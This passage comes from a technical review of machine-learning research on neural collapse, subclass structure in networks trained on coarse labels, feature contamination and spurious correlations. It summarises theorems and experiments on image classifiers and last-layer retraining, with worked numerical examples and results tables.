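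Many networks may never reach neural collapse. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the collapse on training images did not extend to test images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse, even on training data, after training of ordinary length on two image and two text tasks used to study subgroup accuracy.

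### Ten classes from five labels

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* tests whether collapse removes subclasses. It merges the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. It then trains a ResNet-18 on the five pair labels until the network makes no mistakes on the training photographs. By the usual measures, the network's representations collapse into five clusters.

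The original classes were still apart inside those clusters. The researchers calculated the average squared distance between the representations of every two original classes, which counts variation in all directions. Photographs of the same original class stayed closer to each other than to photographs of the class they were paired with. Under complete collapse, an airplane would be as close to a dog as to another airplane. The grouping by original class also appeared earlier in training than the grouping by pair.

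The researchers then tried to recover the ten classes without using their labels. They compressed the representations of each pair to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours together, and split the result into two clusters. They used the ten resulting clusters as labels to train a linear probe on the original representations. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the probe identified the original class more than 93 per cent of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the network had kept only the pair labels, accuracy would have been about 50 per cent, the chance level for two classes. The random starting weights cannot explain the result either, because an untrained network could not match a fully trained one.

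The procedure used two pieces of outside information. The researchers specified that each pair contained two classes, and they matched clusters to class names by trying every assignment and keeping the best. Five pairs of two clusters allow only 32 assignments, so choosing the best one can have added very little to the accuracy.

Training runs in these experiments normally lasted about 350 passes through the data. When the researchers extended one run to 1,000 passes, the original classes were still visible in the distances and the t-SNE plots.

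They also ran the experiment in reverse, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two and training on the resulting 20 labels. Early in training, the representations formed ten clusters, not 20. The network eventually separated the random halves, but the two halves of each class remained closer to each other than to other classes. In both experiments, the structure of the photographs shaped the representations before the labels did.

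The researchers did not test whether the readout responds to the original classes, so the results show only that these classes are decodable.

### Where the structure is weak or missing

The effect depends on the type of network. DenseNet-121 behaved like ResNet-18, but VGG-18, an older design, did not. VGG-18's representations showed only the five pairs, even early in training, when ResNet-18 still grouped photographs by original class. The researchers cannot explain this exception.

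The researchers also tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and some gave much clearer subclass structure than others. Comparisons across the nine need some care because the networks did not all fit the data equally well. The combination with the highest learning rate and the strongest weight decay never reached a very low training error.

The most important limit is that the coarse labels themselves can require a network to learn subclass differences. For example, to recognise a class made up of airplanes and dogs, a network has to tell airplanes from ships and dogs from cats. Airplanes and dogs have almost no visible features in common that the other pairs of subclasses lack, so the network needs separate features for each, even though both get the same label.

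Breeds of dog share most of the features that make them dogs. CIFAR-100 allows a fairer test for such related subclasses, since its 100 classes are divided into 20 natural superclasses of five classes each. A ResNet-18 trained on these superclasses kept some subclasses apart and merged others. Among vehicles, it mixed bicycles with motorcycles but separated them from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among invertebrates, it mixed crabs with lobsters. The subclasses separated much more clearly when the researchers instead grouped the 100 classes at random into 20 superclasses.

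### A proof that subclasses stay apart

The same study includes a theorem about artificial data from four clusters. Each cluster is Gaussian, with points spread evenly in all directions around its centre. The four centres are at distance τ from the origin, in directions at right angles to one another. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label −1. The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the sum of the hidden neurons' values. For an input z between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron's value is z³/3, which is negative when z is negative.

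Let ζ be the dot product of a neuron's weights with the centre of cluster 1, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to that cluster. Leaving out noise, each step of gradient descent increases ζ by about ητ²ζ²/8, where η is the learning rate. After t steps,

ζ(t) ≈ 1 / (1/ζ(0) − ητ²t/8).

The same formula holds for cluster 2. Because the increase depends on the square of ζ, strong positive responses grow much faster than weak ones, while negative responses shrink towards zero. Suppose a neuron starts with a response of 0.1 to cluster 1 and 0.05 to cluster 2. When ητ²t/8 reaches 8, the responses are 1/(10 − 8) = 0.5 and 1/(20 − 8) ≈ 0.083, so the first has gone from twice the second to six times the second.

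Other neurons start with the opposite preference, so the two clusters come to activate different sets of neurons. The neurons' responses to the noise in individual inputs grow much less. According to the theorem, two inputs from cluster 1 end up with far more similar representations than an input from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2. Training produces this separation by amplifying a chance difference in the starting weights, although the loss does not require it.

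The proof is best read as an account of a mechanism, because the theorem applies only to a short period of training and to very high dimensions. This period ends while every neuron is still in the range where its function is z³/3, so the theorem does not cover the late phase in which neural collapse occurs. One of its detailed conditions is that 8κ√d/τ be at most 1/8, where d is the number of input dimensions and κ is the spread of each cluster. For the sample values given with the theorem, κ = 1 and τ = d^0.52, this requires more than 10^90 dimensions.

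Simulations with eight clusters and a few hundred dimensions support that account at realistic sizes. Subclass structure became clearer with more input dimensions and more hidden neurons, but weight decay made no difference.

### A proof that subclass features stay weak

In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove what looks like the opposite. In their model, an image is made up of patches. Some contain a feature common to the whole class, such as the shape of a cat's ears, about as many contain a feature found only in one subclass, and the rest are noise. All the features are equally strong and orthogonal to one another. The network has two layers and uses ReLU activations.

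Before training, the network responds about equally to the common feature and to each subclass feature. But in a class with k subclasses, the common feature appears in every training image, while each subclass feature appears in only one image out of k. Neurons that detect the common feature therefore grow about k times as fast as those that detect a subclass feature.

The slower neurons then cannot catch up, because the gradient almost vanishes once the network classifies the training images with near certainty. This happens when the response to the common feature reaches roughly log d, for patches of d numbers. At that point the response to a subclass feature is at most about (log d)/k, where k is the number of subclasses. For example, if the response to the common feature is 10 and there are 100 subclasses, the response to each subclass feature is at most about 0.1. Training for longer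 does not help, since the bound holds for any number of steps up to a polynomial in d.

A network trained on coarse labels learns subclass features only weakly. However long it trains, it misclassifies a substantial share of hard images, which lack the common feature and contain faint traces of the other class. If the network is trained on subclass labels instead, each subclass feature is as frequent within its own subclass as the common feature is. The network then learns both at similar rates and classifies both easy and hard images correctly.

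Hong and colleagues trained networks on iNaturalist 2021, a set of photographs of living things, using finer labels first and then 11 broad groups. Finer labels reduced the final error when there were fewer than about 1,000 of them. With more labels the error rose again, and random labels gave the highest error. This fits the theorem, but accuracy on the broad groups is only indirect evidence about what a network trained only on those groups would store.

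### What the difference in data explains

The two theorems are compatible because they assume different data. In the four-cluster model, clusters 1 and 2 share only their label. The network can classify cluster 2 correctly only by responding to cluster 2's own centre, so the features that separate the subclasses are the ones the network needs to predict the label. In the patch model, the common feature is enough to classify every training image, and once the network has learned it, the subclass features receive almost no gradient.

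The CIFAR results fit this explanation. Subclasses separate almost perfectly in pairs such as airplane and dog, which resemble the four-cluster model, but only partly in natural superclasses, which resemble the patch model. The experiments with natural and random groupings of CIFAR-100 used the same photographs, type of network and number of subclasses.

That comparison still does not isolate the shared feature. Natural subclasses that share a feature also look more alike overall, so a network might confuse bicycles with motorcycles even if it had not learned a common feature first. A simulation in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* has the same weakness. Similar clusters showed less structure, but they were made similar by moving their centres closer together. A cleaner test would add the same vector to both centres, which gives the clusters a common feature without changing the distance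 between them.

The number of subclasses, k, probably matters as well. The patch theorem requires k to grow with the dimension of the data. With only two subclasses per class, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the same argument would leave each subclass feature about half as strong as the common one, which would make it easy to read. Training length is a less likely explanation, since the original classes were still visible after 1,000 passes.

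The theorems also differ in that the four-cluster theorem compares distances between representations, whereas the patch theorem bounds how strongly the network responds. A feature that is "almost undetected" in the patch theorem may therefore still be decodable. For example, a response of 0.1 may be too weak to determine how the network classifies a hard image, but a probe could still read it if the noise is weaker.

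*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant property of a task as boundary redundancy, the extent to which the boundaries between subclasses are unnecessary for the coarse task. A network that separates cats and dogs from cars and trucks can ignore the boundary between cats and dogs, so redundancy is high. Redundancy is low if the network must instead separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, because it then needs that boundary. Coarse CIFAR-10 is closer to the second task, because cats and dogs are in different coarse classes.

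In networks with one hidden layer of 30 neurons, training on fine labels always improved accuracy on the low-redundancy task but never on the high-redundancy task. The patch theorem predicts that fine labels help when a common feature makes the subclass boundaries unnecessary, but only on images that lack the common feature. An ordinary test set may contain few such images, which could explain why accuracy on the high-redundancy task did not improve. Network size could also contribute, since Pirovano and colleagues found that fine labels helped more when a network had more weights per training image.

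### Features that training leaves out

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, propose that the outcome of the patch theorem is widespread. They hypothesize that once a network has encoded a feature, training tends to keep it and discard similar new ones. They attribute this to weight decay, early stopping and the large steps of SGD.

They illustrate the drawback with a network that can compute two features, φ1 and φ2. The positive examples lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two classes, so the best linear readout misclassifies the rarest of the four points. If that is (−1, 0), the rule "φ1 is greater than 0.5" classifies the other three correctly without using φ2.

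Suppose the network then drops φ2, and in a new task the negative point (0, 1) appears half the time and each of the two positive points a quarter of the time. The negative point's φ1 value of 0 lies between those of the positive points, so a new linear readout can get at most 75 per cent right, whereas it could have reached 100 per cent with φ2.

The example assumes that the network keeps only one feature, so it shows what the hypothesis would imply but does not prove it. Yang and colleagues also limit their argument to networks that still make errors in training, because they expect a network with no training errors to have learned every feature. The patch theorem provides a counterexample, in which the training loss is close to zero but the subclass features are still weak.

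Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which a misleading feature agreed with the label 99 per cent of the time, then retrained only the readout on balanced data. The network reached 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on balanced data throughout. The gap suggests that training on the misleading data left out some useful features, but the 81 per cent accuracy shows that many were still present. In another study, joining the representations of four networks that differed only in their random seed improved transfer to new tasks, which suggests that each network had kept a somewhat different set of features.

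### Training on eight classes

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (May 2026), Mehta and Bonner trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photographs, using between two and 64 classes instead of the usual 1,000. To create the labels, they found the directions of greatest variation in an existing network's representations of the photographs and split the photographs at the median of each direction, so three splits give eight classes.

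Researchers compared networks trained on coarse labels with recordings from human and macaque brains and with people's judgments of which objects are alike. For each system, they measured how much the responses to every pair of images differed, then checked whether the same pairs were most alike across systems. Networks trained on as few as eight classes agreed with high-level visual areas at least as closely as 1,000-class networks did. They also agreed more closely with human judgments for 82 per cent of 1,854 kinds of object. Coarse labels taken from an existing network might pass on some of what that network had learned, but networks trained on eight handmade classes, based on whether things are natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also matched human judgments better than 1,000-class networks did.

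The agreement scores cannot establish that training on eight labels produces a great deal of structure that the labels do not require. Human judgments also divide objects into broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, so a network that merged everything within each group could still score well. Mehta and Bonner also used whichever layer agreed best with the human or animal data, which may not be the last layer, where neural collapse is usually strongest. Measuring how much subclass detail these networks keep would require training probes for the original 1,000 classes.

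The study shows that coarse training reorganises a representation rather than simply removing its finer parts. If coarse training only removed them, a 1,000-class network reduced to its main directions of variation should agree with the brain data as well as a coarsely trained network reduced in the same way, but it agreed less well.

### Finding and repairing weak subgroups

A classifier can be accurate on average but fail on a subgroup that nobody has labelled. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, use the subclass differences that survive training to find such groups. Their method, GEORGE, first trains an ordinary classifier and clusters the final-layer representations within each class. It then trains a second classifier to minimise the average loss on the cluster where that loss is highest, instead of the average over all images.

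One reason to expect weak subgroups to show up as clusters is that if two subgroups of a class had the same distribution of representations, the readout would treat them alike and their error rates would be equal. A subgroup with more errors must have more of its representations on the wrong side of the decision boundary, which makes it at least partly separable. The detail that separates it affects the output, as breed does under the readout (1, 0.1) in the first section. Subclasses can also separate when the network is equally accurate on them, as in CIFAR-10 with five labels.

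The table gives accuracy on the weakest subgroup for three tasks.

| Task | A weak subgroup | Ordinary training | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | Birds on the "wrong" background | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Digits below five or not | The digit 8, after removal of 95% of its images | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| Blond hair or not | Blond men | 40.3% | 53.7% |

The ordinary bird classifier was right 97.3 per cent of the time overall, which hides its low accuracy on one subgroup. Measuring accuracy by cluster revealed much of this problem before any retraining, with 76.8 per cent on the worst cluster. That figure still overstates accuracy on the weak subgroup, because the clusters mix its members with other images.

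Poor clustering limited GEORGE's gains most on the hair-colour task. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88 per cent of them, but they made up only 14 per cent of the cluster. Training with the true subgroup labels raised accuracy on the weakest subgroup to 89.3 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent for GEORGE. GEORGE's figure rose to 87.3 per cent when Sohoni and colleagues clustered representations from a separate network trained on a much larger set of images. On the other tasks, the classifier's own representations worked better.

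Neural collapse is unlikely to explain the poor clusters, because *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* found no strong sign of it on the same face dataset. More likely, the hair-colour classifier represented the person's sex too weakly or mixed it with other differences between faces.

On a fourth task, distinguishing malignant from benign skin lesions, retraining did not help, but the clusters revealed a serious flaw in the original test. Nearly half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch that made them easy to classify. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the patch images, and 0.875 on lesions difficult enough that doctors had ordered a biopsy. A clinic that relied on the overall score would miss more cancers among the difficult cases than it expected. The subclass information in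 a network's features can also reveal private attributes of the people in the data, as a later section explains.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and learning new tasks

Whether subclass detail is worth keeping depends on what the network is used for. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, studied detection and transfer in networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Detection means recognising that an input belongs to none of those classes. Transfer means learning new classes by training a small classifier on the network's frozen representations. Across the layers of one network, VGG17, stronger neural collapse correlated with better detection (0.77) and worse transfer (−0.60).

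Tight clusters leave empty space between the classes, where unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect. But transfer requires the differences that collapse removes, because a classifier can't tell dog breeds apart if every dog has the same representation.

Harun and colleagues therefore divided the work between two parts of one network. They added a penalty to the encoder, which is the main part, to push neighbouring representations apart. They placed a projector after the encoder, consisting of two layers with fixed weights that encourage collapse. The table compares the two parts on eight other datasets. The detection error is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the network accepts when it is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones.

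| Network and part | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

An ordinary VGG17 had a transfer error of 49.5 per cent and a detection error of 94.9 per cent, so the divided network did better at both. It lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on its original 100 classes. Detection remained poor, since even the best version accepted nearly two-thirds of unfamiliar inputs.

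The comparison between encoder and projector does not prove that collapse causes the trade-off, because the two parts also differ in depth and design. Changes to the projector alone give mixed evidence. Fixing its weights instead of training them strengthened the collapse and reduced the detection error from 74.0 to 65.1 per cent. But a one-layer projector collapsed slightly more than the standard two-layer one, and its detection error was 87.4 per cent. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the projector was less collapsed than the ordinary version of the network and still detected unfamiliar inputs better. Collapse, as measured by NC1, can therefore be only one of several influences on detection.

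Some independent evidence supports the claim that collapse makes transfer worse. Hui and colleagues had already found that, in some settings, stronger collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new tasks.

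## Irrelevant features that gradient descent adds to the weights

The irrelevant detail discussed so far mostly survives because training fails to remove it. Gradient descent can also add irrelevant features to a network's weights, even ones that are uncorrelated with the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens and proves it for a simple kind of network. These features count as unused only because the label does not depend on them, but the network's output does, so it can go wrong when they change.

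### Core and background features

The proofs concern artificial inputs, each of which is a sum of features whose directions are at right angles to one another. Core features determine the label y, which is 1 or −1, and background features do not. Feature j has a direction mⱼ and, in each input, a random strength zⱼ between 0 and 1. The input is

x = Σ y zⱼ mⱼ (over the core features) + Σ zⱼ mⱼ (over the background features).

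A core feature is positive in one class and negative in the other, while a background feature has the same distribution in both. Suppose the task is to tell dogs from cats and the background feature is the brightness of the scene. If photographs of dogs are on average as bright as photographs of cats, brightness does not help predict the label.

In the test data, the core features behave as before, but every background feature has a strength between −1 and 0, as if all the new photographs were dark. A network that ignored the background would perform just as well as before. The set-up excludes some more familiar explanations of failure, because the background features do not predict the label and the core features alone are enough to predict it. All the directions are also orthogonal, so a single matrix could separate the core features from the background features.

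The network has one hidden layer with ReLU activations. About half of its neurons count towards "dog" and the rest towards "cat", and their readout weights stay fixed. Training uses SGD with weight decay and the hinge loss, max(1 − y · output, 0), which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

### Why the gradient raises the weight on brightness

If a neuron's output raises the network's score for "dog", each step of gradient descent adds to the neuron's weights a small multiple of every dog input for which it fires, meaning that its value before ReLU is positive. The step also subtracts a small multiple of every cat input for which it fires. Inputs for which it does not fire have no effect on its weights, because ReLU is flat below zero.

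The core features are positive in dogs and negative in cats, so adding dogs and subtracting cats both raise the neuron's weights on these features. The neuron's response to dogs grows and its response to cats shrinks, until it fires for nearly every dog and almost no cats. From then on, only dogs change its weights. Brightness is positive on average among dogs, so each step also raises the weight on brightness, and cats no longer cancel the increase.

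Suppose that the two classes are equally common and every feature has an average strength of 0.5. If the neuron fires for a share p of the dogs and a share q of the cats, whatever their brightness, the average push on each weight is

- core feature: 0.5 × 0.5 × p + 0.5 × 0.5 × q = 0.25(p + q)
- background feature: 0.5 × 0.5 × p − 0.5 × 0.5 × q = 0.25(p − q)

| Neuron | Fires for dogs | Fires for cats | Push on core feature | Push on background feature |
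|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Some preference | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Fires only for dogs | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear, so every input counts | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |

Gradient descent increases the brightness weight of a neuron that fires only for dogs as much as it increases the neuron's weight on a core feature. If only dogs affect the neuron's weights, the gradient does not separate features specific to dogs from features shared by all the photographs. Neurons that count towards "cat" develop in the same way, acquiring negative weights on core features but positive weights on brightness.

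Weight decay does not solve the problem, because it shrinks the background and core weights in the same proportion.

The push is proportional to the feature's average strength. If the strength averaged zero, the push on a neuron that fires only for dogs would be 0.5 × 0 = 0. Subtracting the average from every input should therefore remove most of the effect in the first layer. It would help less in deeper layers, because ReLU never produces negative numbers, so the next layer's inputs usually have positive averages.

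### How the mixture affects the output

The harm comes from combining core and background features in one neuron before applying ReLU. Let c be the strength of a core feature, 0.5 for a dog and −0.5 for a cat, and let b be the brightness, a background feature. Suppose training produces a dog neuron with value ReLU(c + b) and a cat neuron with value ReLU(−c + b), and the output is the dog neuron's value minus the cat neuron's.

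| Photograph | c | b | Dog neuron | Cat neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, normal light | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat, normal light | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dog, dim light | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dog, dark | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, dark | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network works perfectly in normal light, and in dim light its output is weaker but still correct. In the dark, neither neuron fires, so the dog and the cat both get the representation (0, 0) and no readout could distinguish them, even though the core feature in the input has not changed. Without ReLU, the output would be (c + b) − (−c + b) = 2c at any brightness.

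### What the theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues prove four things about networks and data of this kind, provided that there are enough features and input dimensions:

- After enough training, a fixed share of the neurons fire for almost every input in one class and almost none in the other.
- These neurons have substantial weights on both core and background features.
- The loss on new data like the training data approaches zero, but the loss stays large when the background features shift.
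- If one removes ReLU and leaves the rest of the set-up unchanged, the background weights do not grow beyond roughly their random starting size.

The third result is about loss, and a large loss does not always mean a wrong answer. The network classifies the dog in dim light correctly despite a hinge loss of 0.5. The shift in the theorem is also severe. Every background feature moves outside its training range at once, in the direction that silences the neurons. A brighter photograph would do no harm in the example above.

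Simulations with 32 core features, 32 background features and 256 neurons matched the theorems' predictions. The effect also appeared with a nonlinear label rule, with three other activation functions, and with a variant of Adam instead of SGD. It even appeared when the network was trained to output the strengths of the core features, where the training target contained no background information.

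### Students that copy a robust model

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment similar to that last simulation on real images. They used CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions and which lose unusually little accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. One CLIP model served as the teacher for a student network with the same design but random starting weights. They trained the student on ImageNet photographs to reproduce the teacher's representations, then fitted a linear probe to each network, again using only ImageNet. They tested both on five collections of images that differ from ImageNet, including sketches and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

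| Design | ImageNet, teacher | ImageNet, student | Shifted images, teacher | Shifted images, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 76.2% | 76.3% | 51.5% | 41.4% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.2% | 79.7% | 60.6% | 48.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |

The four ResNet students almost matched their teachers on ImageNet but were 8 to 12 percentage points worse on the shifted images. They still closed about half of the robustness gap between CLIP and ordinary networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. The loss depended on the kind of shift. The largest ResNet student was 1.6 points behind its teacher on a newly collected set of ImageNet-style photographs, but 15.6 points behind on sketches.

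The other comparisons are less clear. The ViT-B/16 student was already worse than its teacher on ImageNet, so it had not copied the teacher well. The same was true of students trained on wildlife photographs and on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings and drawings. The student trained on microscope images of tissue matched its teacher on familiar data but was 3 points behind on images from a new source.

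Zhang and colleagues argue that misleading features in the teacher's representations cannot explain the gap, because they should affect teacher and student alike. They also cite a study in which CLIP stayed robust after researchers removed the training images most similar to the test sets. But the comparison is still unequal, because CLIP learned from a far more varied collection of images than ImageNet, and many different functions match it on ImageNet photographs but not on sketches. Feature contamination might cause the student to learn the wrong function. Another possible cause is that sketches may vary along directions in which photographs hardly vary, and the student's weights keep much of their random starting values along those directions.

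The experiment also does not show whether the student's representation of a sketch lacks the right information or the probe cannot read it. The probe was trained only on photographs, and the student might encode the same information differently for sketches. Training a new probe on sketches, with the student frozen, would distinguish the two cases.

### Evidence from deep networks

The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, two classes and a fixed readout. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer several observations that fit their account but do not prove it.

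They found that neurons in trained image networks tend to respond strongly to a few classes and weakly to the rest, as the account requires. However, neurons in the later layers of ResNet-50 and in every layer they examined in a vision transformer already fired unevenly before training, so training cannot be the whole cause of the unevenness. A separate measure of selectivity was higher in the students than in untrained networks, and it fell on unfamiliar images. Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a student's answer also showed less weight on the main object after the style changed.

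In another experiment, the researchers added a brick-red border to CIFAR-10 photographs. The border was unrelated to the label and left the original picture intact. Red appeared in many of the features they visualised in a late layer of a ResNet. This shows that the network had encoded the border, but not that the border affected its answers.

Their most interesting conjecture is that pre-training on varied data gives irrelevant features linear directions of their own, which a readout can ignore, rather than removing them. To test this, they used images of the same objects in four styles and fitted the classifiers without sketches. The CLIP version of ResNet-50 then classified 85.7 per cent of sketches correctly, compared with 76.5 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Yet a linear classifier also identified an image's style more accurately from CLIP, with an error rate of 0.19 per cent compared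 with 1.02 per cent for the ordinary network.

The more robust network therefore still represented style. But style was about 99 per cent decodable from the ordinary network too, so the small difference in decodability can hardly explain the gap in accuracy on its own. The important factor in the theory is whether individual neurons mix style with the object before a nonlinearity, which a probe on the final representation does not measure directly.

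### When the irrelevant feature does predict the label

Most research on irrelevant features and distribution shift concerns spurious correlations. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) defines these as patterns that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the true rule. In one of its examples, a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

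If brightness is spuriously correlated with the label, averaging 0.9 among dogs and 0.1 among cats, gradient descent pushes a linear neuron towards it by 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. Learning brightness lowers the training loss for any network trained on such data. Collecting equally bright photographs of dogs and cats would remove the spurious correlation, but it would not prevent feature contamination, which occurs when the averages are equal.

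Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying spurious correlations, combines pictures of land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. In 95 per cent of its 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions with different percentages of matching backgrounds, then tested them on the original kind of image and on birds against plain grey. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of test images it classified worst.

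| Training images | Original images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds recognised birds almost perfectly once Kirichenko and colleagues removed the background. It had learned what birds look like, but the background overrode that information. If a network has learned both features, retraining the readout may be enough to correct it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrained only the readout, on a small set of images in which the background did not predict the bird. On standard tests, this method, called last-layer retraining, matched or outperformed methods that need much more computation.

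The Waterbirds networks had started from ImageNet weights, so their bird features may have come from that earlier training. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was an easily learned shortcut. The bottom half showed the object that determined the label (a car or a truck in the hardest version). When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of training images, a probe could identify the object almost as well as it could from a network trained without the shortcut. When the digit always matched in training, the networks got every mismatched image wrong. A probe could still identify the object if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it was a car or a truck.

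### Why the readout relies on the shortcut

Training the readout doesn't favour the more reliable feature, even when the representation contains both. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the features' scale. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the readout's weights, and gradient descent tends towards small weights even without it. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so training can favour it even when it is less reliable.

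Suppose a representation stores the bird as 1 or −1 and the background as 5 or −5. To contribute 1 to the output, the bird needs a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the squared size of the weights. The background needs a weight of only 0.2, which adds 0.04, or 25 times less. The readout can classify most images by their background and fit the exceptions using chance differences between images, but those differences do not help it classify new images.

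Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the representation so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Holstege and colleagues simulated a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time and had five times the scale of the real feature. Their theorem covers the case of many samples and even more noise dimensions. For the simulation's values, it implies that after whitening the spurious feature contributes only about 2 per cent as much to the output as the real one, whatever the spurious feature's scale. Whitening also improved robustness on standard datasets, and it can be used without knowing what the spurious feature is. However, it can inflate uninformative directions when there are about as many dimensions as samples, and it cannot restore information that earlier layers have lost.

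The data used for retraining also matter. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* examines why retraining sometimes seemed to help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. The researchers varied the size of the minority groups, such as water birds on land, in both the original training data and the new data. Retraining gave clear gains only when the minority groups made up a larger share of the new data than of the original. Some earlier successes came from new data that were more balanced than they appeared, or from methods that gave extra weight to images the network had got wrong.

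This result helps explain retraining and supports the view that the problem was in the readout. With the same balance between groups in the data, retraining only the readout gave roughly the same accuracy on the worst group as training the whole network, most clearly on a dataset of online comments. If the original network had failed to learn the features needed for the minority groups, retraining the whole network should have done much better.

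### When retraining the readout is not enough

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical images. They found that it could raise accuracy on the worst group but that the retrained networks remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a shortcut can prevent a network from learning the real rule. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number, the shortcut, equals the label except in a small share λ of the inputs. The network has one hidden layer with ReLU, and SGD trains both the hidden and output layers.

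The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially from the start. Once they are large, the network classifies most inputs with a wide margin, so the gradients from those inputs are small and it learns little about the real rule. Gradients shrink in a similar way in the patch theorem from the previous section, which keeps subclass features weak. If λ shrinks towards zero fast enough as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on inputs where the shortcut works and zero on the rest. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut.

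LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, if λ stays fixed, the network eventually learns the real rule as well. It keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons, which a new readout could ignore. This agrees with the results on the two-part images, where the object was easy to decode after training with 1 per cent exceptions but not always after training with none. It also helps explain the disagreement with Hermann and Lampinen, whose networks sometimes suppressed a useful feature. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that networks learn the useful features well in many practical cases.

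Feature contamination can also keep a retrained readout from working. In the example with dark photographs, both neurons output zero for dogs and cats alike, so no new readout can tell them apart. In Waterbirds, the test data combine familiar parts in new ways, such as a water bird on land. The network has seen many land backgrounds, and its neurons still receive values within their usual range. In Zhang and colleagues' model, by contrast, the background features take values that never occurred in training. These values can push the neurons' inputs below zero, so that the core features are lost along with the background.

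The Waterbirds results fit this distinction. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 75.2 per cent accuracy on the worst group of original images, even though it could not have learned a spurious background. Training with balanced backgrounds raised this to 91.9 per cent. The first network had not been trained on real backgrounds, while the second had learned to classify birds despite them. This does not show that contamination caused the errors, since the network may also have mistaken backgrounds for parts of birds.

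Last-layer retraining is therefore most likely to work when the shortcut has some exceptions in the training data and the test data contain new combinations of familiar features. It is likely to fail when the shortcut has almost no exceptions and the real rule is much harder to learn, or when unfamiliar values deactivate the neurons that carry the core features. One way to check is to train a probe for the core feature on the frozen representations of shifted images. If the probe succeeds on new images of the same kind, a better readout can fix the problem. If even a flexible probe fails, the earlier layers probably need to change. For contamination, Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting weight updates to the directions of the core features, but nobody knows in general how to find those directions without being told which features are core.

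### Features that share a neuron by chance

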